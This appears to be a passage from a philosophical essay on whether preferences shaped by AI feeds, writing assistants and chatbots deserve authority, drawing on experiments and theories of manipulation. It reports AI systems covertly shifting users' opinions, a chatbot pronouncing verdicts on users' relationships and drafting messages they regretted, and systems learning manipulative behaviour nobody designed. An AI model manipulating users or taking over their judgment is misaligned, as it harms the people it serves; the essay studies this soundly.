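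The survey came soon after the writing and covered only one subject. A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in Science Advances in March 2026. It had 2,582 participants, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*. Participants wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. These questions are about what the law should be, so the answers express preferences more clearly than opinions about social media do.

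As before, participants who saw the biased suggestions moved toward the assistant's position. Scientific American reports that this included people who used none of the suggested text. For these people, reading the suggestions seems to have been enough to change their opinions, without their having to talk themselves into the position by writing it down. Participants generally did not think the suggestions were biased, and they did not notice that their own opinions had changed.

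The researchers warned some people beforehand that the assistant might mislead them and told others afterwards that it had been biased, but neither message noticeably reduced the shift in their opinions. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that labels on AI products will protect users. Still, a general warning leaves people to work out which of their opinions the assistant affected. Showing participants their answers from before and after, side by side, might have worked better.

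### Value judgments and goals in real conversations

In these experiments, researchers chose the subject and the direction of the influence, whereas people who use a chatbot at home choose the subject themselves and often ask it what to think or do. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025.

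One group of researchers calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her values, or her actions conflict with those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her position.

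The researchers could rarely tell what someone's values were from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for these effects. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A user who occasionally asks for an opinion on a moral question gets a low rating, while one who says she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance gets the highest. The ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose test of agreement on a scale with only four levels.

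Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

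When value judgments were at stake, users nearly always asked for them, such as whether they had been wrong or whether a partner's behavior was acceptable. Claude often answered with a verdict, calling the partner toxic or manipulative, and sometimes told the user to leave. Users seldom objected. Suppose a woman asks whether her boyfriend's message was rude and, forty messages later, intends to end the relationship. Claude helped produce this new goal. It may be a good goal if the boyfriend really is cruel, and a friend might have told her the same thing.

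The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found that people had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. One typical phrase was "it wasn't me". In the December sample, the researchers found no case of someone making a distorted value judgment.

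This last result is weak evidence that such cases don't occur. The researchers looked at single conversations, and they could recognize a distorted value judgment only if the user came to see it as a mistake and told Claude. A man regrets a cruel message because he still has the values he had before he sent it. If months of conversation had changed those values, he would not regret the message, and this method would not detect the change. The same problem arises with beliefs, since most people who had adopted a distorted belief went on believing it.

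### How users rated these conversations

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those with the same potential to distort value judgments or actions. The share was also higher than average for conversations in which a user had actually adopted a distorted belief.

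Users gave well below average ratings to conversations where someone had acted against her values or made a value judgment that was not her own. Unlike the December sample, the rated conversations included some distorted value judgments. This may be because people who leave ratings are not typical users, and the researchers warn that rated conversations may overrepresent problems. The method also partly explains the low ratings, because it identified many of these cases by the user's regret.

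People's ratings suggest that they approve of being told what to think until something goes wrong. But the ratings don't show that they prefer this to being asked what they think, because they never saw how that conversation with Claude would have gone. Some may like getting a clear answer, which is a reasonable thing to want.

Training a chatbot on this kind of approval might make it more willing to make judgments for users. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model's scores to choose among them. The chosen answers took over the user's judgment about as often as randomly picked ones. The scoring therefore neither favored such answers, as users apparently did, nor discouraged them.

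Potential distortion became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not establish why. New versions of Claude came out at about that time, but people may also have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### From group averages to a person's values

The experiments on feeds and writing assistants compared randomly assigned groups, so they are good evidence that these systems change opinions, but much weaker evidence about whether they changed any particular person's opinion. In the X experiment, about 25% of people who switched to the algorithm called the Trump investigations unacceptable, against about 20% of those who did not switch. If the algorithm moved nobody away from that opinion, then about 20 of every 25 switchers who held it would have held it anyway. The algorithm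 shaped the opinion of the other five, but neither they nor the researchers can tell who they are.

Small average effects can still matter in politics, because five people in a hundred can decide an election. Science News raises the possibility that one biased model with enough users could shift a whole population's position on a policy. But a few weeks' exposure usually appears to change an individual's views modestly on some questions and not at all on others. Nobody knows whether years of exposure have a larger effect or whether people stop responding.

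There is little direct evidence about deeper values. Gauthier and colleagues found shifts on several subjects at once, which could reflect a change in values, but the feed also carried posts about those subjects, and party loyalty did not change. Longer studies are possible. Denton and colleagues cite one that followed cancer specialists who used AI for a year, although it tracked their expertise and not what they cared about. To study values in a similar way, researchers would need to assign people to different systems, ask them about many kinds of choice, and ask again long after they had stopped using the system. It is reasonable to believe a chatbot could have changed the voter's mind about the road charge, but without such a study there is no comparable evidence that it could change how much he cares about clean air.

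## Testing AI-shaped preferences for authority

Even if we knew that AI systems had produced the listener's taste for ambient music, the voter's support for the road charge and the companion user's attachment to her app, we would still have to decide how much weight these preferences deserve. The answer depends on which test of authority we use.

### Endorsement and the wish to scroll less

All three people pass a simple endorsement test, since each would stand by the preference if asked. Brown offers a more developed account, which focuses on two dimensions of authenticity, or being true to oneself. The first, which he takes from Frankfurt, is volitional alignment, or acting on desires one endorses on reflection. A lawyer lacks it if she chose law to please her parents but really wants to be a painter. The second is self-understanding. The lawyer can't act on her wish to paint until she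 realizes that she doesn't endorse pleasing her parents as a motive.

Brown thinks today's recommenders damage volitional alignment because they rely on behavior, such as clicks and viewing time, that reveals little about second-order desires. A man who watches a video for twelve seconds may enjoy such videos and want more of them, may think they waste his time, or may have stopped scrolling because his wife was talking to him. The system records the same twelve seconds in each case and will probably show him more such videos. Brown is applying the economist Amartya Sen's argument from the 1970s that nobody can work out people's preferences just by watching what they choose.

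Brown concludes that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design. This goes a little too far, since a system that can't detect what people want to want may still provide it by accident, and often will if most people are content with what they click on. We need to know how often what people click on differs from what they want on reflection.

Brown cites an experiment that gives part of the answer. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits for each phone app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could raise that day's limit. Some people who reached a limit could get extra time, in most cases after a delay of up to 20 minutes, and others could not.

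Participants received no payment for setting limits, but 78% of those with the feature set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group with the feature spent 22 minutes a day less on the six apps than the group without it, a 16% reduction. On average, those with the feature were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, which people wouldn't usually do if they wholeheartedly wanted to use the apps that much.

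The researchers also paid some participants to cut their use for three weeks. Four to six weeks after the payments ended, these people were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than others, which suggests that use is partly a habit. The researchers combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, cause 31% of use. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), adds that habit formation alone need not make people worse off, since it may reflect learning. The listener's taste also grew through repetition, but this is concerning only if she wishes she listened less.

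The experiment supports Brown's charge for some people much more than for others. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The average effect may be smaller outside the study, because the researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal.

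More importantly, the limits show only what people thought about the time they spent on the apps. A man who limits himself to 40 minutes of YouTube may have no doubts about his love of pottery videos. The group with limits still spent 84% as much time on the apps as the group without them. Many people apparently scroll more than they think they should, but this doesn't show that they reject the tastes they acquired while scrolling.

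Brown also argues that recommendations can help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, noticed that Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and that Spotify had offered her a "sapphic" playlist. She came to realize that she was bisexual. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to people deferring to algorithms about their own minds, because making up their minds is their own job. Brown replies that House did not defer, since the recommendations prompted a question that she answered herself. She may always have been attracted to women, but if she would not otherwise have wanted to explore that attraction, her wish to do so was AI-shaped, and few preferences seem to have a better claim to respect.

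### When the system also shapes the person's standards

The main objection to relying on endorsement is that a system that shapes what someone wants may also shape the standards she uses to judge those wants. Friedman's obedient wife is an example from ordinary upbringing, and Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, discusses a similar case. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that accounts of authenticity often check whether a decision fits someone's present values but assume she formed those values authentically.

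The companion user could be in this position. Suppose she has talked every night for eight months to an app that is never tired or late and never needs a favor. She has come to think that a friend who needs cheering up is not much of a friend. When she asks herself whether she approves of her attachment, she compares the app with her sister by this new standard and judges the app better. Her endorsement is sincere and considered, but the standard behind it came partly from the app.

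People often do not notice this kind of influence. Buijsman and colleagues point out that in the experiment with the opinionated writing assistant, only 10% of participants detected the assistant's bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% did when it contradicted that opinion. They also describe a study in which people classified medical images with the help of a biased AI system. The participants kept making more errors of the same kind in a second task, after the system was removed.

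Both experiments measured opinions or judgments soon after the exposure. Neither shows that an AI system can change the standards by which people judge their friendships or careers, and Buijsman and colleagues only postulate that such changes build up gradually. So the objection is right that the endorsement test has a weakness, but there is little evidence so far about how often the problem arises.

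The possibility that someone's standards were shaped can't be enough to discredit their endorsement, just as an outside origin isn't enough to discredit a preference. The companion user's friends believe that being needed is part of friendship, and they probably learned this from their parents.

A more useful test is whether someone would still approve by standards the system did not supply. The companion user could think back to what she valued in her friends before she had the app, or spend two months without it and then reconsider. If she still approved, the app's influence on her standards would be a less likely explanation. The test is imperfect because influence can outlast exposure, as it apparently did for people who stopped using X's algorithm. It is also harder to apply if she gets her news, advice and company from the same system, because fewer of her standards will have come from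 elsewhere.

### Learning where a preference came from

The historical test may seem to avoid the problem because it concerns how the preference arose. Buijsman and colleagues propose a minimal version, which requires that a person be able to become aware that her values have shifted. Otherwise she can't judge whether the change fits who she is.

Suppose the listener learns from an article that her music feed worked like the jazz loop. She says she doesn't care, because the music is good.

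She has not rejected the process, so she passes. But her indifference could have several causes. She may have thought about the process and found nothing to object to. She may have got bored and stopped reading about it halfway. Or she may have let software choose for her for so long that no alternative occurs to her. Only the first would be much evidence that her taste deserves respect.

Still, someone can reasonably think about where a taste came from and not mind. The listener's enjoyment does not depend on any claim that the article could disprove. The voter's opinion is different, because he supports the road charge on the basis of facts and arguments that the chatbot supplied. If he learns that the company had adjusted the chatbot to favor road charges and says he doesn't care, he is making a mistake. He ought to check those facts and arguments, and if they are sound, he can stop worrying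 about where he heard them.

The listener's reaction may also depend on how her taste was formed. If her feed had instead worked like the pop campaign, playing ambient music to shape her taste, she might have ended up with the same taste but felt differently about it. The historical test takes this difference into account, while a test based only on her present attitude to the music would not.

Most users can't find out which history is true. Facebook has a feature that explains why a user is seeing an advertisement. Graff describes an explanation for a bath bomb advertisement that mentioned the user's interest in personal care and haircare. It did not explain why the advertisement appeared when it did, although timing can greatly affect whether someone buys.

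People who lack an explanation tend to invent one. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she is behaving like a conservative, and she sees less of her conservative relatives to correct this. But the system may have chosen the posts because of the part of London where she lives. If so, Farah has rejected a side of herself that doesn't exist. Someone could reject an innocent preference in the same way, or accept a suspect one because she has heard a flattering story about it. The historical test is reliable only when the person has a true account of how the preference formed, and Brown notes that even the technical means to explain the most sophisticated recommenders don't yet exist.

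### Reasons and commitments

Graff's account depends less on what people know about algorithms. It sets two conditions for an autonomous life. A person must be able to act for normative reasons, meaning considerations that really count in favor of what she does, and her decisions must fit with her wider commitments, projects and plans. Both conditions are matters of degree, and she only has to meet them often enough.

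In Graff's main example, a woman called Alice logs into a social media site one evening and sees photo after photo of her friends at parties. She grows dissatisfied with her own quiet evenings. An advertisement for a ticket seller appears. She clicks on it, finds a concert by a band she vaguely likes, and buys tickets for herself and a friend. The site's algorithm had learned that people like Alice tend to click on ticket advertisements after seeing party photos, especially in the evening.

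Alice may not have acted for a good reason at all if only a passing feeling of inadequacy moved her. Graff grants that she would more clearly be responding to a reason if the site had told her that she seemed to want more active evenings, and she had thought about it and agreed. She might still fail the second condition, because she had decided to spend her free evenings learning French, and the photos made popular activities seem more important than they would have in a calmer mood. Graff doesn't think one concert matters much, but if the site has the same effect every time she opens it, she will never learn French.

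This second condition covers a problem that the other tests can miss. Each time Alice goes out, she might approve of going, know why she saw the advertisement, and have a decent reason to buy the ticket. After a year, she could still find that she had spent the year in a way she never chose.

But Graff's own discussion reveals a difficulty with the test, because what people do affects what they are committed to. If Alice goes long enough without studying, she may begin to doubt that she is someone who cares about languages. Once she gives up French, her concerts no longer conflict with anything, and her life is coherent again. So she would fail the test while she was being influenced and pass it once the influence had succeeded.

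Requiring Alice to keep her old commitments wouldn't solve this. Graff expects autonomous people to change their commitments in response to new experiences and insights, and Alice may really have discovered that she prefers concerts to French. A conflict with her existing plans therefore gives her a reason to stop and think while she still remembers what she had meant to do, but it doesn't show that the old plan was better.

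### Control over the change

One proposal from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, bases the legitimacy of a change in someone's values on self-determination. On this view, the change is legitimate to the extent that she directs it herself and can slow it, stop it or change its course. The proposal concerns only how the change happens, not whether the new values are good.

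Its examples are people who come to love jazz. A man falls asleep at a concert a friend took him to, but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening carefully, goes to more concerts, and ends up loving the music as much as his friend does. A woman joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love the music. She ends up with the same taste, but most people would say only her change was illegitimate.

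The proposal also includes a harder case, in which a recommender shows a lot of jazz videos to someone with no particular opinion of jazz. A few weeks later, this person is obsessed, reading books on jazz and going to concerts. Unlike the man's change, this one was not self-directed, and the recommender may have made it harder to stop and reflect. But it involved nothing like the cult's coercion, so the proposal treats the change as partly legitimate and partly not.

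The listener is in much the same position. She could have skipped any song, but she never set out to like ambient music. The man who suspected he was missing something did set out to change his preference, and he could also have stopped. The voter had a good deal of both kinds of control, since he raised the subject, asked the questions and could have ended the conversation.

One of the counterexamples offered by readers of the proposal compares some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. If a person would approve of such a change both now and later, when she knows more, it may be acceptable even though she can't turn back. The reply is that we don't know what this better-informed person would approve of, or whether there is only one answer. Insisting on control will rule out some good changes, but abandoning it would risk much worse ones. Insisting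 on it seems a sensible policy for someone designing a powerful system, but it is less convincing as a way to judge a person who has already changed and is glad she did.

Another reader points out that people constantly take on the values of new social groups they join. They may only pretend to hold these values at first, but they come to hold them sincerely. Hardly anyone plans this, and we rarely object. A third reader mentions values that powerful people have encouraged for their own purposes, such as jingoism or the importance many employees attach to professional success. These examples suggest that some values we treat as normal may not have a legitimate history either.

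The proposal also treats preventing legitimate change as a harm. A society that kept people from developing new interests would restrict their freedom even if it satisfied all their present wants. Similarly, on a smaller scale, an AI assistant that suggests hobbies to a man based only on what he already values may never show him anything he could grow to love. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a related effect of metrics, in which graded students pay attention to what the grades measure and lose sight of things like curiosity.

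One reader rejects the premise, arguing that our deepest values are the ones we don't want to change, and that only our views about how to serve them should develop. Even if so, people are often unsure which values those are and need new experiences to find out. Brown has a similar worry about giving users complete control of their feeds, since House would probably never have asked for the playlist that made her think about her sexuality. Brown suggests that a recommender could show users the patterns it has found and let them choose whether to get more of the same.

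So a feed that played the listener only guitar bands would not have respected her preferences just by leaving them unchanged. She would have kept her old taste partly because the feed never gave her a chance to revise it.

### Where the three cases come apart

The tests give clearer answers if we add some details. Suppose ambient music doesn't interfere with anything else the listener wants to do. Suppose also that the voter changed his mind mainly because of a false figure for hospital admissions, and that the companion user has long planned to rejoin her choir but stays home every week to talk to the app.

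| | Listener | Voter | Companion user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the preference now | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps by a standard the app influenced |
| Would accept its history | Probably | No, once he learns the figure is false | Depends on how the app works |
| Has good reasons for it | Yes, she enjoys the music | No, unless he finds others | Yes, her evenings are better |
| Fits wider commitments | Yes | Yes | No |
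| Controlled the change | Could stop, but did not set out to change | Mostly | Did not set out to change, and may find it hard to stop |

Control over a change in preference doesn't guarantee a good result. The voter took the most active part in changing his own mind, but his preference has the weakest support because he asked sensible questions and got a false answer. The listener was fairly passive, but there is little to say against her taste, since not having planned to like a kind of music is not much of an objection to liking it.

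The companion user's difficulty is narrower than her friends suppose. The conflict with her plans is a reason not to stay in on choir night, but it is no reason to give up the app altogether, just as Alice's French lessons are no reason for Alice to give up music.

### Tastes formed by upbringing

A test strict enough to rule out the listener's taste is likely to rule out many other tastes. Consider a woman whose parents took her to church every Sunday from the age of four. She did not choose to go and couldn't leave. Her parents praised her when she sang, and she was too young to understand how this affected her. She is now fifty and loves hymns. If a taste has authority only when the person set out to acquire it or could have stopped the process, her love of hymns has none. The same is true of many people's favorite food and football team.

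A critic of the listener's taste could accept this and say that most tastes have little authority. That reply leaves the critic with no special complaint about AI. It also implies that a friend choosing a present for the hymn singer has no reason to care what she likes.

The critic might instead make an exception for childhood. Children need to acquire some values before they can assess any, so somebody has to influence them without their informed consent. Adults already have values they can consult. This is a good reason to judge children and adults differently, but the exception doesn't cover tastes that adults pick up without planning to. A man who starts to love sailing because he married a sailor already had values, and no one thinks his love of sailing is suspect.

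The philosophers Nys and Engelen raise a related objection. They argue that accounts like Graff's assume people would act autonomously if nobody influenced them online, even though accidental features of our surroundings lead us astray all the time. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, so online influence can reduce it even if people are never fully autonomous in ordinary life. Graff also argues that a company can wrong its users by exposing them to a risk, just as exposing someone to asbestos is wrong whether or not she develops cancer. The claim that recommenders create an additional risk depends on their ability to target individual weaknesses in ways that everyday interactions do not.

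If that claim is right, it supports a complaint against the company. But as with the mathematician and her father, that complaint doesn't by itself discredit what the person now wants.

The requirement of good reasons holds up best when we compare AI influence with upbringing. A false hospital figure is a poor basis for an opinion whether it came from a chatbot or from the voter's father. But this requirement is little help in judging tastes and attachments, since people often have no reason for them beyond enjoyment or affection. Present endorsement also holds up, because the hymn singer endorses her love of hymns, as most people endorse most of what they grew up with. If we rely on endorsement alone, however, we will miss cases where the same influence produced both the preference and the approval.

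The historical test is defensible if it concerns what a person would accept now, on learning how her preference was formed, rather than what she would have accepted at the time. The hymn singer passes because she knows how her parents raised her and doesn't mind. We then also have to let indifferent users pass, unless something has interfered with their judgment. For many AI-shaped preferences, though, nobody can tell users what they would need to know about how those preferences were formed. Failing Graff's coherence condition can still be a reason to look more closely at a preference, but if it were decisive, we would discount every new passion that upset someone's plans.

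The self-determination requirement has to change the most. We can ask whether people are now able to examine a preference and act against it if they decide to, but we can't require them to have started the process that shaped it or to have been free to leave that process. The hymn singer, who could not walk out of church when she was four, can leave the choir at fifty. Being able to give something up can't mean being able to do so without pain, because then parents' love for their children would fail the test. It is no objection to the companion user's attachment that she would be sad to lose her app, but it would be a serious objection if she could not bring herself to spend a single evening at choir practice.

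## Whether AI influence differs from ordinary social influence

The hymn singer's church did to her much of what critics accuse feeds of doing, so it is awkward to discount the listener's taste and not hers. Her case suggests a general defense of AI-shaped preferences. According to this defense, the parity argument, we should treat them as we treat preferences that come from other people.

### The parity argument

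Everyone's preferences come partly from other people. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* adds that laws, schools and markets make some decisions easier and others harder for everyone who lives under them. Removing all these influences wouldn't uncover a purer set of preferences.

People also can't see most of this influence. The hymn singer remembers the singing, but not the hundreds of small signs of approval that came with it. Her mother couldn't list them either, and if asked why she praised singing more than drawing, she might well have made up a reason.

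Churches, schools and fashions have been through a process similar to the tuning engineers do to keep people coming back to a feed. People who accept the points above often cite that tuning as the reason a feed is different. But congregations kept the hymns people wanted to sing and dropped the others, churches that couldn't hold on to their members' children closed, and shops reorder the coats that sell. The music the hymn singer had heard on Sundays by the age of four might have survived two centuries of this selection, which nobody needed to plan.

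We respect her love of hymns anyway. The parity argument is that we should respect the listener's taste too, unless someone can name a feature of AI influence that ordinary influence lacks and that bears on a preference's authority. Many proposed features fail this last requirement. A feature might show that a company wronged the listener, as the father wronged the mathematician, or that a government should regulate feeds, without giving us a reason to discount the listener's taste.

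Critics who distinguish AI influence from ordinary social influence usually point to optimization pressure, scale or opacity. A recommendation feed's influence differs from a mother's in all three respects and many others, so comparing the two directly won't show which difference matters. It is better to compare cases that differ in only one respect.

### The same concert from a friend and from a feed

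Graff illustrates optimization pressure well with two cases. In one, a feed shows Alice a concert advertisement just after photos of her friends' parties, because it has learned that people like her tend to click at that point. In the other, her friend Brandon happens to message her at the same moment to invite her to the concert. Her mood is the same in both cases, and her decision is no more rational in one than in the other. Many people would say that the feed manipulated her, but hardly anyone would say that Brandon did, since he knew nothing about her mood.

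Whether they are right depends partly on whether manipulation requires intent. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) say it does, defining manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. Influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by asking herself what was affecting her.

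This gives them an answer to the parity argument. They agree that countless things influence us, but think we don't feel constantly manipulated because we can usually notice these influences, understand them and allow for them. They also think covert influence does some harm even when it benefits the person. They imagine a man who has fought a bad habit all his life and one day finds it gone. He would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed him.

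On this definition, Brandon's influence isn't manipulative because he had no such intention. But the feed may not count as manipulative either, since it is hard to say who had the intention. Graff considers the company, its employees and the algorithm. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions beyond those of the people in it. Each employee may have worked on one part of the system without foreseeing what the whole would do to someone like Alice. Whether software can have intentions is even more controversial. Nys and Engelen find a manipulative intention in Google's advice to app makers to consider several ways of making money, but Graff points out that this doesn't show what kind of influence Google had in mind.

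In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues against the other half of the definition, that manipulation has to be hidden. He describes Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has never planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk also argues that if manipulation had to be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride would stop being manipulative as soon as the customer saw through him. Whether he manipulated anyone would then depend on how alert the customer was.

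Susser and colleagues can reasonably reply that the salesman tried to manipulate the customer and failed. Zaire is a harder case for them, because the advertisements affect her even though she understands them better than almost anyone.

Klenk thinks manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether his method shows her any reasons for it. A shop assistant manipulates a customer in this sense if he tells her that a coat suits her and would have said so even if it didn't. Many parents also manipulate their small children, using whatever gets them to brush their teeth. Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible, so on his account calling an influence manipulative does not condemn it. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he replaces "careless" with "indifferent" because readers had pictured someone lazy instead of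 a cunning schemer.

This account supports the parity argument, since it implies that the hymn singer's parents probably manipulated her too. But it still requires an aim, so the question of whose aim lies behind the feed remains. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that AI systems can learn manipulative behavior that nobody designed or wanted, which makes the question pressing.

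On Pepp and colleagues' view, manipulation does not require an aim. As Graff reports it, an act by a person or machine is manipulation only if its tendency to influence people in a certain way partly explains why it happens. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, they add that the influence must tend to bypass rational decision-making. Brandon would have sent Alice the same message at the same time even if she had been in a good mood, but the site shows her the advertisement at that moment because advertisements shown at such moments get clicks. The jazz loop and the pop campaign differ in the same way, since only the pop campaign's songs were chosen for their effect on the listener's taste.

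This view explains our reactions to Alice's two cases well, but it doesn't separate AI from other social influences. Hymns stay in the hymnal partly because they move congregations. If a hymn moves people in a way that bypasses their judgment, Pepp and colleagues have no obvious reason to exempt it. The difference between hymns and AI is one of degree, although it could be large. Churches took generations to find out roughly what held a congregation's attention, while a feed may need only weeks to identify what holds Alice's on a weekday evening.

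Graff thinks Pepp and colleagues are on the right track, but that their view is hard to apply in practice because nobody can usually explain why a complex learning system made a particular selection. Graff also thinks a company shouldn't escape blame just because it doesn't understand its own product. Graff therefore treats wrongful online influence as a kind of negligence, like exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong whatever the company intended. On this view, online influence is wrong when it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, at least if no other consideration outweighs this.

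Graff thinks the risk is predictable partly because feeds are unselective. A man might describe starving children vividly to get his friend to donate to famine relief, but he ought to hold back if he knew that his friend had decided, after long thought, to spend his limited money on protecting nature. A system trained to get clicks isn't limited in this way, and will exploit a passing mood whenever doing so improves its score.

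Graff's account is the most useful of these for judging companies, because investigators applying it would look at what happens to users, which is easier to establish than what someone at the company intended. But the negligence it describes is not unique to AI feeds. Parents who teach their daughter that doubt is sinful predictably put her autonomy at risk when they could refrain, and it seems right to criticize them too.

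### What optimization does to a preference's authority

Everything so far concerns the influencer, so it gives us no reason to treat Alice's desire for the concert differently in the two cases. Whether she would love the concert or would rather have been learning French doesn't depend on who told her about it.

In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue more generally that a person can be manipulated without losing autonomy. They imagine Cordula, who uses an app that helps her question social conventions and live by her own goals. She stops seeing several old friends, trains for a triathlon, and endorses all of it on reflection. They think she is autonomous, yet they sense that the app has too much power over her and has manipulated her. The example is not decisive, since someone could deny that she was manipulated or doubt that she is autonomous. But the mathematician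 example shows more clearly that a person can be treated badly and still have a preference that carries full authority.

Optimization can nevertheless make a preference less reliable as evidence of what is good for someone. Suppose Alice feels like going out on 100 evenings a year. On 80 of them she is in an ordinary mood, and she would be glad she went out on 72 of those. On the other 20 she has just been comparing herself with her friends, and she would be glad she went out on only 8.

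Brandon knows nothing about her moods, so he invites her out on both good and bad evenings. When she wants to accept, there is an 80% chance that she will be glad she went. A feed that advertises only on her 20 bad evenings, because she clicks most then, lowers this chance to 40%. Wanting to go out may feel the same to her in both cases, but the feed makes that feeling a much worse guide to whether she will be glad she went.

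The numbers are invented, and the effect depends on what the system optimizes for. If a feed picked the evenings when she would be happiest to have gone out, her desires would be a better guide than before. So optimization justifies giving a preference less weight only to the extent that the system's target differs from the person's good. This difference may be small for the listener, since she skips songs she doesn't enjoy. It was larger for the simulated travelers whose chatbot learned to talk them out of their trips. Whether a company's commercial interests justify reducing the weight further is a separate question.

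### One influencer and millions of people

Comparing two imagined versions of the voter's conversations about the road charge isolates the effect of scale. In one, he is the only person in his city who uses the chatbot. In the other, 200,000 people use it. The chatbot gives him the same arguments and figures in both, so his reasons for supporting the charge are equally good or bad. On that basis alone, his preference has the same authority in both.

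In 2022, two political philosophers used this gap between individuals and populations to criticize "automated influence", the use of AI to gather data about people and target them in order to change their behavior. They distinguish complaints that a person can make on her own behalf from objections to the kind of society that results. On privacy, exploitation and manipulation, they think that critics who look only at individuals miss the more serious problem.

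Privacy is a good example. A company may need data from only a fifth of a population to train a system that infers sensitive facts about everyone else. A person who refuses to share her data therefore gains little privacy, and only a rule that applies to everyone would protect her. Exploitation works similarly. One person's data is worth almost nothing because other people's data can replace it. But whoever collects data from enough people gains knowledge and power that those people might have bargained over if they had been able to act together.

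Their argument about manipulation assumes that targeted advertising rarely changes what a particular person does, and that people become harder to sway as more is at stake for them. Switching brands seldom matters much, and changing a vote usually makes no difference to the voter's own life because one vote almost never decides an election. But a campaign with a 1% chance of swaying each of a million people can expect to sway about 10,000, which could be enough to win. The philosophers call this "stochastic manipulation", and they worry less about who wins than about a few people having such power over everyone else.

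They also think this kind of advertising could damage democracy even if it didn't work. People tend to believe that it influences others but not themselves. Someone who thinks their opponents are controlled by others has little reason to argue with them or take their votes seriously.

The critique is less convincing when it claims that manipulating someone is a smaller wrong if the attempt was unlikely to succeed. The philosophers defend this claim by supposing the opposite, that each of the 10,000 people in the example was wronged as badly as if success had been certain. They also assume that a failed attempt is nearly as bad as a successful one. It would follow that the 990,000 people who ignored the campaign have almost as strong a complaint as someone whom the campaign was certain to manipulate, which seems absurd. But we could avoid this result by rejecting the assumption about failed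 attempts, because a woman whose vote the campaign changed has lost something that a man who scrolled past has not. In that case, the 10,000 may have a serious complaint.

Newer evidence gives some reason to doubt the premise that influence is weak when a decision is important, which came mainly from research on advertising. People who ask a chatbot whether to leave a partner have raised the subject themselves and want an answer. Sharma and colleagues found that some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. This doesn't show how often chatbots change such decisions, but it makes the premise risky to rely on. The premise that average effects are modest has held up better. For example, switching on X's algorithm moved some political opinions by only about five percentage points.

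Other evidence suggests that the critique was too confident about harm when it said that automated influence had clearly helped to detach many people from political reality. Neither the Meta experiment nor the one that switched X's algorithm on and off detected a change in polarization, although lasting effects from earlier years remain possible.

Scale can also mean how much of a person's life an influence takes up. Cosmos Institute estimates that recommenders already mediate about a fifth of our waking lives. The estimate is rough and assumes that recommenders steer about two-thirds of the time people spend on social media, streaming video and music. But a four-year-old's parents take up far more of her life than that. If this kind of scale reduced authority, it would count more heavily against the love of hymns than against the love of ambient music.

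### Agreement that comes from one source

Scale makes more difference when people treat each other's preferences as evidence. Suppose the voter becomes more confident because most of his neighbors have also come to support the road charge. If one neighbor read a traffic report, another has a cousin in a city with a similar charge, and a third counted the cars outside her son's school, they probably made different mistakes, which will tend to cancel out. If they all got the same false figure for hospital admissions from the same chatbot, they made the same mistake, so their agreement should not make him more confident.

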